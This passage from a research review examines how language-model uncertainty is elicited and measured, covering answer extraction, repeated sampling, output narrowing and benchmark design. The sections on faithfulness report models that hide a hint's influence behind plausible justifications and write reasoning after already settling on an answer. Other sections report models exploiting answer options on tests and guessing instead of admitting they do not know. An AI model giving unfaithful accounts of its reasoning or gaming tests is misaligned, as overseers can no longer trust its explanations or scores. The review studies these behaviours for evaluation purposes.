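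Refusals caused much of the mismatch, and replies that began with a word such as "Sure" caused some of it. In both cases, the label probabilities describe a reply the model would not have written. These probabilities were also easy to distort. When the prompt illustrated the format with "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, whose written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

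The choice of method also affected knowledge scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from largely the same team, found that written answers were also more stable for models whose two methods often disagreed. For Gemma 7B, the methods disagreed 56.8% of the time, and reordering the options gave an answer entropy (a measure of inconsistency) of 0.87 for first tokens and 0.56 for written answers. For Mistral 7B, they disagreed only 10.2% of the time, and the entropy was 0.52 for both.

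These models are now old, and the mismatch was smaller in models that followed instructions better. Newer reasoning models pose a different problem. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried to read letter probabilities from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In all 425 attempts, the model began with a block of reasoning, so the first token was not a letter.

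### Errors in extracting the answer

Reading the written answer instead means finding it in the text. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had people identify the intended answer in 1,000 replies from eight small models, and compared three automatic methods with their labels. One searched for phrases such as "the answer is B", another used first-token probabilities, and the third used xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement with the human labels, using the larger xFinder model:

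| Method | Fixed answer format | No format instruction | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| First-token probability | 0.94 | 0.75 | – |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Agreement between people | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A fixed format makes the answer easier to extract but can lower the score. On science and mathematics questions, the models scored about 2.5 percentage points higher without the format instruction when xFinder extracted the answers.

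The errors most relevant to hidden uncertainty occur when the reasoning and the final letter disagree. In one reply, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The human annotators recorded such replies as having no valid answer. When Molfese and colleagues constructed 1,000 replies of this kind, the larger xFinder model flagged 1.9% of them as having no valid answer, and the smaller one flagged 0.6%. For replies that argued for several answers at once, the larger model flagged 10.9% and the smaller one 0.9%. Both models reported an ordinary choice for the rest. An evaluator who keeps only the extracted letters would therefore miss most of the contradictions that a cross-tabulation should reveal.

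Simple rules can also make errors that go unnoticed. In Rastogi's study, models chose one option and explained why they had ruled out another. An early version of the extraction rule recorded the rejected option as the choice in 17.1% of the replies that Rastogi could check. Had the error remained, Rastogi would have reported six statistically significant effects instead of four.

### Reading a probability before or after the reasoning

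The studies from 2024 suggest trusting the text over the first token, but *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) shows that the first token can be more informative. The paper tests models that predict shoppers' behaviour, such as whether someone will use a coupon. Most were versions of Qwen3.5-27B with extra training on consumer data. In the "scored" test, the model had to answer yes or no, and the researchers read the probability of "yes" from the first token. In the "generated" test, the model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before they took the same reading.

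They compared the predictions with what the shoppers did, using AUC, which is how often a shopper who acted ranks above one who didn't. The scored version ranked shoppers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by up to 14.5 points on a 100-point scale. The exception was a model without the extra training, which did 2.2 points better after reasoning. GPT-5.5's token probabilities aren't available, so they had it state a number before or after its explanation. Stating the number first was 1.4 points better.

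The written reasoning often left out the most useful evidence. On the grocery-coupon task, past coupon use was the best predictor of future use. The rank correlation between one model's scored predictions and past use fell from 0.72 to 0.31 after the model wrote its reasons. Only 17% of those explanations mentioned past use, and many instead used stock phrases about prices, regardless of the shopper. So a plausible explanation may omit facts that a model's direct answer reflects, and an answer given after the explanation may then be less accurate.

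Probabilities can give a better ranking and still be inaccurate. The next table shows one model's results on 2,000 coupon offers, of which shoppers used 19.9%. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

| How the researchers obtained the probability | AUC | Brier score | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, no reasoning | 0.697 | 0.469 | 75.9% |
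| First token after written reasoning | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21.3% |
| Stated probability, before any verdict | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22.2% |

The three methods rank the shoppers almost equally well, but the direct first-token reading predicts nearly four times too many uses. An evaluator who took its 76% as the model's confidence would be badly misled. The stated probability has the best Brier score here, though it ranked shoppers 4.6 points worse for a model whose first-token probabilities were already accurate. All the tasks were retail predictions, and most of the models had specialised training, so the effect may differ in size in other evaluations.

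### Where a forced choice works better than probabilities

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, gives evidence for forced choices. The study tested models on which word to stress in a reply. An English speaker asked "Who did Phil give a book to?" would reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the stress in eight ways, such as capitals or bold type, and tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

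One method compared the probabilities the model assigned to each whole sentence. Another showed the model both sentences, in both orders, and asked which was better. Comparing probabilities was more accurate for small models, but asking the model to choose was more accurate for several larger ones, by a wide margin for three Gemma 4 models. The largest of these reached 95.3% accuracy, the best result in the study.

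Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so both sentences are improbable as output and the difference between them is hard to detect. In a forced choice, the model only has to judge emphasis already in the prompt. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell less for forced choices, which now significantly outperformed sentence probabilities in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five.

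In this case the forced choice revealed knowledge that the other method partly hid. Yes-or-no questions about single sentences did poorly, so the advantage may come from presenting both options together. The result shows that a probability does not necessarily reflect a model's knowledge better than a prompted answer does. It doesn't contradict the criticism of first tokens in *My Answer is C*, because Pasternak also read the forced choices from the probabilities of "A" and "B", after averaging out the effect of order.

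### Whether the explanation reflects what drove the choice

A balanced explanation would be direct evidence of doubt if it were faithful, meaning that it accurately described how the model reached its choice. It may be unfaithful because the model settled on an answer before finishing the explanation, because the explanation omits something that influenced the answer, or because the model hedges out of habit.

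Two studies of reasoning models found that they often settle on an answer early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. It typically jumped to a high, stable level well before the end, often in a single step. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to read answers from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy MMLU questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. Responses to difficult science questions showed more genuine reasoning. When a model backtracked or wrote that it had realised something, the probes almost always found a large shift in its leaning elsewhere in the same response. Such reversals may therefore be better evidence of real doubt than a list of pros and cons.

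Difficulty also mattered in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Jia and Mu inserted an error into a correct chain of reasoning, deleted the steps after it, and had Gemma 2 9B continue. When the error was expressed in words, such as a false claim that the right option was wrong, the model went on to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. On the easy questions, the model mostly reached the right answer despite the error, so a doubt written in the reasoning might have had no effect on its choice either.

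The evidence on omitted influences is more disputed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. Models usually picked the hinted answer and justified it, but almost never acknowledged the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. When models were allowed to reason at greater length, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. Even so, an evaluator who reads a single short explanation can't assume that it includes everything that influenced the answer.

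A more practical standard is whether the explanation helps predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has other models predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question, with and without its explanation of the original answer:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The paper concludes that explanations help. An explanation can pass this test even if it leaves out part of the cause, and a partial explanation may be enough for someone who wants to know how firm a choice is.

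Rastogi tested whether individual reasons that models gave affected their choices. Models chose among several films or people, each with a short profile, and named a fact missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact, or an irrelevant sentence as a control, and asked again. In the clearest comparison, with three models and about 380 items, only the relevant sentence made the model switch to the rejected option on 25 items, and only the irrelevant one did on 7. The stated reason therefore seems to have had some influence, but the vast majority of choices didn't depend on it. The effect was weaker when the two sentences were similarly fluent, and three other models showed no clear effect.

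A separate problem is that models can hedge by habit. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" in 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely its other sampled replies contradicted that sentence, then averaged these estimates for each phrase. The averages were close together and changed between tasks. Using them to estimate GPT-5's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 gave an average error of 0.11 within a task and 0.26 on a different task.

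Models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast with sentences that had no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges may therefore be informative even when its choice between "probably" and "perhaps" isn't. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) also judged such phrases unreliable, specifically as a guide to whether answers were correct.

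### When a balanced explanation is good evidence of doubt

How much a balanced explanation reveals depends on how often the model writes one when it has no doubt. By Bayes' rule:

odds of doubt after = odds of doubt before × P(balanced | doubt) / P(balanced | no doubt)

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is in doubt about a question. With these invented rates, a balanced explanation would change that estimate as follows:

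| Balanced when in doubt | Balanced when not in doubt | Chance of doubt after a balanced explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 70% | 33% |

The evaluator can estimate the middle column by including questions where the model's choice is known to be firm, preferably on similar subjects. A model that has learned to present both sides of every political question may give balanced explanations for nearly all of them.

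A balanced explanation is better evidence of uncertainty if the prompt didn't ask for arguments on both sides, and if the model wrote it before choosing or in a separate run. It should also fit the model's other behaviour. If the explanation gives two considerations equal weight, strengthening one of them should tend to change the choice, and the stated probability should not be close to 0% or 100%. If the model keeps choosing A with a stated probability of 99% whatever the evaluator changes, the balanced wording is probably a matter of style.

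These checks matter most on questions where the model is likely to be unsure. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be more uncertain about an answer when it depended more on reasoning steps that did not logically support it. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across all models and datasets. When a model is unsure, its explanation may therefore be a poor account of how it reached its answer.

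In the 200-item example, 30% of the explanations were balanced. That would be good evidence of hidden doubt if the model wrote balanced explanations for only 2% of questions where its choice was firm, but weak evidence if it did so for 25% of them.

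## Repeating the question and asking for a whole distribution

A balanced explanation is indirect evidence of doubt. An evaluator can look for doubt more directly by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model to give a probability for every option in a single reply. The two methods can give very different results for the same question, and neither necessarily measures how unsure the model is.

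### Measuring how much the answers vary

To sample repeatedly, the evaluator runs the same prompt N times in separate conversations, at a temperature above zero, and puts equivalent answers into groups. The share of runs in each group gives the answer distribution, and its entropy measures how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of runs in one group, and the sum covers all the groups. If 10 runs produce six As, three Bs and one C, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.90. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Other splits compare as follows:

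| Split of 10 runs | Share of the leading answer | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9/1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 5/5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 6/3/1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 10 different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

The 6/3/1 split has a higher entropy than the 5/5 split even though its leading answer is more common, so the leading answer's share is worth reporting as well as the entropy.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement between runs with the confidence that models stated. Each measure was scored by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, agreement scored 0.89 and stated confidence 0.64. For GPT-4o on factual questions, the scores were closer, at 0.69 and 0.64. Both models are old, and the strongest current ones may state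 more informative probabilities.

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the answers can show why they differ. When Nan and colleagues asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some replies named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, who took over in July. The model had information about both men, but the question was ambiguous because both held office that year. In another case, five replies gave electrical energy as what a flashlight battery starts with and five gave chemical energy, which reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. Clarifying the question greatly reduced the entropy of the answers when the question was ambiguous, but had little effect when the model lacked the knowledge. An evaluator can apply the same test by asking about August 1920.

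An entropy threshold can be misapplied if its unit is unclear. Nan and colleagues counted a question as highly uncertain if its entropy was above 0.89, but they didn't state the base of their logarithm. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit (base 2) or 0.69 nats (base e), so it would exceed the threshold only if they measured in bits.

### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

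Free text needs an extra step, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If 10 replies name Paris in 10 different sentences, exact matching gives an entropy of 2.30 nats, although the answer never changed. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the replies by meaning, then applies the same formula to the groups.

The grouping can also hide real disagreement. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that measures of similarity in meaning may treat 52, 53 and 54, or x + 1 and x + 2, as near-equivalents, though at most one answer in each set can be right. Suppose the 6/3/1 split above consisted of six replies of 52, three of 53 and one of 80. Merging 52 with 53 would produce a 9/1 split and reduce the entropy from 0.90 to 0.33.

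Shi and colleagues avoid this by comparing option labels exactly, numbers by value, and formulas by mathematical equivalence. They compare only prose by meaning, where two replies can count as the same if each implies the other. An evaluator who automates the grouping should still have someone read a sample of the groups, particularly for questions with entropy close to zero.

### When every run gives the same answer

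If all the runs agree, the entropy is zero, but the model may still be uncertain. It may repeat a letter, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in 20 out of 20 runs on one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, or follow a consistent rule for breaking ties. The company hosting the model may ignore the temperature the evaluator requested. Training may also have left the model unable to vary its answers even when it has a reason to.

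Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this last possibility by telling models how often to give each answer. In one task, they told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 runs at temperature 1. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. But when they asked for the distribution in a single reply, it gave about 70% and 30%.

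They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, answering A every time gives a distance of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target.

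Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one answer per run, on five tasks ranging from a fair coin to uneven choices among five options. Every one of these prompts had an average error of at least 0.43. Telling the model about its own bias, giving it examples and having it reason step by step didn't help much. The two prompts that asked for the whole distribution instead each had an average error of 0.03.

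One failed prompt had GPT-4o pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The model followed the rule every time, but the numbers it picked ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of runs.

Newer models had the same problem to different degrees. On a similar set of tasks, when the target was 70%, GPT-5.4 gave its leading answer 77% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its own every time. Across five newer or larger models and five tasks, the sampling error exceeded 0.2 in 21 of the 25 model-task combinations. When the models wrote a list of 20 answers in one reply, the error never exceeded 0.05.

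However, such a list can't replace 20 separate runs, because its answers aren't independent choices. GPT-4o wrote its lists in nearly the same order every time, alternating heads and tails for the coin, for instance. It was arranging answers to fit the requested proportions, so the number of times each answer appeared reflected those proportions.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the spread

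Temperature can widen an answer distribution only if the options' probabilities are reasonably close to begin with. The relevant quantity is the gap between two options, ln(P(A)/P(B)), which temperature T divides by T. A 70/30 split has a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85 nats. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of more than 14 nats for GPT-4o on this task. To turn 14 nats into a 70/30 split, T would have to be:

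T = 14 / ln(7/3) ≈ 16.5

The highest temperature that OpenAI's interface allows is 2. With a gap of 14 nats, the model would choose B this often:

| Temperature | Chance of answering B |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| 2 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 16.5 | 30% |

Even if the interface allowed a temperature of 16.5, it would also raise the probability of thousands of irrelevant tokens, and the model would probably write nonsense. The gap was only 3.75 nats for a 50/30/20 target, but matching the first two shares would still need a temperature of about 7. On the 70/30 task, the gap was 6.5 nats before Jang and colleagues added the instruction to split the answers, so the instruction made the output more lopsided.

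### How post-training narrows the answers

Developers first train a model to predict text, and then give it further training, known as post-training, so that it follows instructions and writes better replies. The developers of OLMo 2 released a version of the model from every stage, which allowed Jang and colleagues to see where the sampling error grew:

| Version of OLMo 2 7B | What the added stage rewards | Average error |
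|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example replies | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimisation | Replies that raters preferred to others | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Answers that pass an automatic check | 0.442 |

The average error also rose in three other model families, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Further training alone doesn't seem to be responsible, because a version of Qwen trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, had an error of 0.17, about the same as the base model.

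The base models received example questions and answers while the finished models received ordinary chat prompts, which could have affected the comparison. Jang and colleagues checked this by keeping the prompt fixed and gradually adding the weight changes from instruction training. Qwen's error still rose, from 0.20 to 0.46. Because each OLMo stage builds on the previous one, the results don't show how much damage any one stage would do alone. The base models weren't reliable samplers either. The models tested from all four families were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

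This matters for any evaluation that treats agreement between runs as confidence. Two models could have the same grounds for doubt and still give answers with different entropy because one had more post-training. An evaluator comparing models by entropy therefore needs questions where the right degree of doubt is known, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with stated contents.

### Whose distribution the model describes

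Jang and colleagues also tested repeated answers as a substitute for survey respondents. Some researchers describe a person in the prompt, ask the language model for that person's answer, and repeat this for many descriptions. GPT-4o answered 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys this way, as 100 different people. Its average error against the real survey results was 0.46. The error fell to 0.22 when the model instead estimated the population's answers in a single reply per question.

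GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 runs for 57% of the pairs of person and question tested. A real person might do the same, so this alone does not show a mistake. The evidence of a mistake is the error in the totals, which did not improve when the descriptions matched each question's actual respondents (0.48). Describing the whole distribution was also more accurate on the 25 questions where the descriptions of people were worst, with an error of 0.34 against 0.49.

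None of this shows that GPT-4o had doubts and hid them. In the 70/30 task, the prompt supplied the percentages and the model only had to repeat them. In the survey task, it estimated what Americans think, which it could do confidently without being unsure of anything itself. A model might know that many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and still answer Canberra every time because it is certain. An evaluator has to choose the request that matches the claim:

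| Request | What the reply describes | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer A 70% of the time" | A target in the prompt | The target, over many runs |
| "What share of Americans would choose each option?" | A population | Survey results |
| "How likely is each option to be correct?" | The model's doubt about a fact | How often options with that probability are correct, and the model's bets |
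| "How strongly do you favour each option?" | The model's preference | Its choices when one option gets better or worse |

Only the last two bear on held uncertainty, and Jang and colleagues didn't test them. Their study establishes that repeated single answers can fail to reproduce a distribution the model is able to write down. It doesn't establish that a written distribution about the model's own doubt would be accurate. (That depends on the model, as Smolin and Wilder's comparison of stated probabilities with decisions showed.)

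When they varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description between runs, the survey error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect. In other evaluations too, repeating an identical prompt can miss variation that a small change of wording would reveal. But varying the prompt mixes the model's uncertainty with its sensitivity to wording, so the evaluator should record which version produced each answer and calculate the entropy both within and across versions.

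### One-word answers that most models share

Repeated answers can be nearly unanimous even when no answer is better than the others. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", and asked for one word, with eight runs per prompt. Oak made up 95% of all the answers about trees, and hammer 95% of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

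These shares combine runs from different models, so they don't give the answer distribution of any one model. They show that answers can agree for reasons other than certainty. A model can answer "oak" eight times without treating "birch" as wrong. Its response set contains hundreds of trees, almost none of which appear in the single answers. Agreement between models is also weak support for an answer, since the models may share a tendency to give it.

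The one-word limit is an obvious suspect. Parikh removed it and recorded the first answer that each longer reply committed to. Most of the common answers persisted:

| Category | Most common answer | With the one-word limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 94% | 95% |
| Flower | Rose | 93% | 85% |
| Fruit | Apple | 83% | 84% |
| Colour | Blue | 81% | 77% |

Names were the exception. With the one-word limit, Picasso was the most common painter at 59%, while longer replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh, whose full name doesn't fit in one word. When Parikh ranked the models by how unusual their answers were, the rankings with and without the limit had a correlation of only 0.58. For these questions, then, the limit explains little of the overall concentration of answers, though it considerably affects which model seems most original.

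The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with published data on human answers. Word frequency doesn't explain the models' favourites, as only 14 categories had a leading answer that was also the most common word in general use among the answers given. Post-training seems to matter, as in Jang and colleagues' sampling tests. In three model families with public intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning moved models furthest towards the common answers, and later stages changed little.

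### The same question answered in JSON

Developers and evaluators often ask models to reply in JSON, a standard data format, so that a program can easily extract the answer. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated an earlier version of the one-word test with 31 prompts and 44 models, changing only the requested format.

Asking for JSON raised the share of "serendipity" from 41% to 64% and cut the number of different words from 52 to 36. The leading answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. Asking for XML narrowed the answers by a similar amount. YAML and CSV had no clear effect across all the categories, and putting the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Forcing the software to accept only valid JSON narrowed the answers no further than asking for JSON did, so the narrowing came from how the models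 responded to the wording of the request.

The effect varied widely between models. Only six of the 44 changed by a statistically significant amount, all towards the common answers. Individual answers could still change completely. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra named mango in all 20 ordinary chat runs and apple in all 20 JSON runs. Claude Fable 5 still named mango in 19 of 20 JSON runs, but when asked for a colour, it went from never naming cerulean in chat to always naming it in JSON.

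GPT-5.6 Terra's answers had zero entropy in both formats, so anyone who saw only one set would conclude that its choice was completely stable. The elicitation artefact appeared only when the two sets were compared. Parikh tested 144 unusual answers that models had seemed to favour in chat, with 20 new runs in each format, and JSON significantly changed the distribution for 76 of them. An evaluator who needs JSON for automatic scoring should therefore also run a sample of questions in plain text.

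### Asking for probabilities over many options

Asking repeatedly for a single choice becomes impractical when there are hundreds of options, because most would never come up. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, judged this method infeasible for a list of 300 American airports. Instead, they had nine open-weight models write a probability for each destination that a described traveller might choose, and repeated each request up to 20 times.

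The most likely destinations settled quickly, but the less likely ones kept changing. For travellers from Indianapolis, one reply from Llama 3.3 70B gave some probability to 19 destinations, and 20 replies together covered 32. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the number rose from 29 to 100. A single written distribution can therefore show the leading options fairly well without reliably showing what the model would rule out.

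The models also disagreed with one another, despite their stability. Llama models of different sizes had the same five leading destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, and the choice of model affected the distributions more than changes to the prompt did. Huang and colleagues tested whether the distributions were reproducible, not whether the probabilities matched real travel. If each model reliably writes its own distribution, repeating the request won't show which distribution is accurate, or whether a model would act on its numbers.

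### Training a model to give several answers

Ordinary training often rewards a single correct answer, which gives a model little reason to mention alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give several different answers in one reply, each with a confidence. For K answers, where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is its stated confidence, the reward was:

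reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

The first part of the reward gives one point for each correct answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the confidences. One of the paper's examples gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. If tuberculosis and pneumonia were correct and bronchitis was not, the reward would be 2 − (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3, or about 1.69. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would raise it to 1.98. The model gains by finding more correct answers and by stating accurately how likely each answer is.

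The table shows results for medical cases in which several diagnoses can be correct. "Coverage" is the measure Puri and colleagues used for how many correct diagnoses a set of three contained, and the single-answer model had to answer three times to produce its set. These two versions had the first part of the reward but no reward for confidence:

| | Coverage | First answer correct | Tokens used |
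|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single answers, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Trained on single answers, then asked for three at once | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Trained to give three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

Simply asking for three answers reduced token use nearly as much as the training did, but increased coverage by less than a third as much. Both approaches made the first answer less accurate. A developer judged only on that answer would have a reason to avoid this kind of training, even if a doctor would find the longer list more useful.

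Adding the reward for confidence made the stated confidences more accurate on the medical cases, but on trivia questions with missing information, the model still tended to give its three candidate answers confidences that added up to 1. The correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been much lower. An evaluator who asks any model for several answers with probabilities should therefore include "none of these". Otherwise, the model may spread all its confidence over a list that omits the right answer.

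### Tests that require the same answer every time

Two projects published in late 2026 score consistency in its own right. Google DeepMind wrote 544 easy prompts in groups of four closely related tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and made about a fifth of them public. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right in every run and on every task in a group. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the leader on this stricter measure as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4%.

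Some of this fall would occur even if errors were random. Each group contains 16 answers, from four runs of four tasks, so a model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 16 right in only 61% of groups. The actual average was much higher, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain groups. A user would probably find a model with this error pattern more dependable than its single-try score suggests for most tasks, and less dependable for a few.

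The 85.8% can't be generalised to all easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The strict score also counts being wrong once the same as being wrong every time. The top models scored 100% when only one success was required, which suggests that they could usually do the tasks but did not do so reliably. None of the scores measure whether the models were unsure, since a model could be confident in every run and still misread the picture in one.

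Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked at consistency over a longer period in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and read the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. They counted a chatbot as consistent if its answer stayed materially the same over time and across wordings. They found a few clear failures, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

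Repeating a question daily shows what the public receives, but the results are harder to interpret than those from 20 runs in one afternoon, because the company may have updated the chatbot or the facts may have changed between runs. An unchanged answer about current asylum support, for example, could be out of date. Full Fact therefore also scored whether answers were accurate and up to date, and found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. To separate random variation from change over time, an evaluator could run each question several times a day and compare the variation within days with the variation between days.

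### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to detect any disagreement or to measure its size. Even if every run gives the same answer, the model may have other answers. The middle column below shows how common those could be, at 95% confidence. The last column shows the approximate margin of error for a leading answer with a true share of 60%.

| Runs | Possible share of other answers if all runs agree | Margin of error for a 60% share |
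|---|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 26% | ±30 points |
| 20 | Up to 14% | ±21 points |
| 100 | Up to 3% | ±10 points |
| 200 | Up to 1.5% | ±7 points |

If four runs all agree, other answers could still make up as much as 53% of the distribution. Parikh went from four runs to 20 because four could not distinguish a model's usual answer from one repeated by chance. Nan and colleagues used 10 as a compromise between reliability and cost. Ten runs can show that a model's answers are badly split, but they can't distinguish a 60/40 split from a 75/25 one. Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy, because they miss rare answers.

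Each additional version of the prompt increases the number of replies needed. A test of 1,000 questions with 20 runs and two option orders takes 40,000 replies, and reasoning models may write thousands of tokens in each. Jang and colleagues' simulated respondents took 10,000 calls, while their population estimates took 100 and were more accurate. Asking for a written distribution is therefore a sensible first step where its accuracy can be checked.

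Adding questions usually improves an estimate of a model's average score more than repeating the same ones. Repeated runs are worthwhile when the claim is about individual questions, such as whether the model has a firm view on a particular dilemma. An evaluator can run every question 10 times, then run the questions on which the conclusion depends another 100 times. The final figures for those questions should come from the new runs alone, because questions chosen for their unusual first results would look more unusual than they are if those results were included.

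## How answer options and right-or-wrong grading affect knowledge benchmarks

Most knowledge benchmarks report only the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and two features of these tests can distort that percentage. If the test lists options, a model can pick the right one without knowing the answer. If the test grades every reply as right or wrong, a guess may earn a point, but "I don't know" never does.

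Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has no idea about the other 40. Its expected score depends on the format and on what it does when it doesn't know:

| Format | Guesses when it doesn't know | Replies "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Four listed options | 70% | 60% |
| Free text | 60% or slightly more | 60% |

If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, blind guessing on the rest adds about 10 correct answers when each question has four options. In free text, guessing adds almost none, but a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so a score of 60% could mean that the model made up 40 answers or that it said 40 times that it didn't know. Removing the options eliminates any clues they contain, but discouraging guesses requires a separate change, penalising wrong answers, which would not eliminate those clues on its own.

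### What models gain from seeing the options

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. The models could reason in writing in both versions. The main comparison used only questions with free-text answers that a program could check, such as numbers and formulas.

According to the paper, all models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the answer options, and reasoning models gained even more. That can't be true of OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, because it scored 77.3% without options and so could have gained at most 23 points.

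Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. Raman and colleagues' measure of exploitation removes that part, and can be written as:

E = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free)/k]

A_options and A_free are the model's accuracy with and without options, and k is the number of options. The part in square brackets is the score a model would get if it used the options only to guess at random on questions it would otherwise get wrong. With four options, a model that scores 50% in free text would score 62.5% this way. If it scores 90%, guessing doesn't explain the other 27.5 points. Nearly every model scored higher with options than guessing alone would produce.

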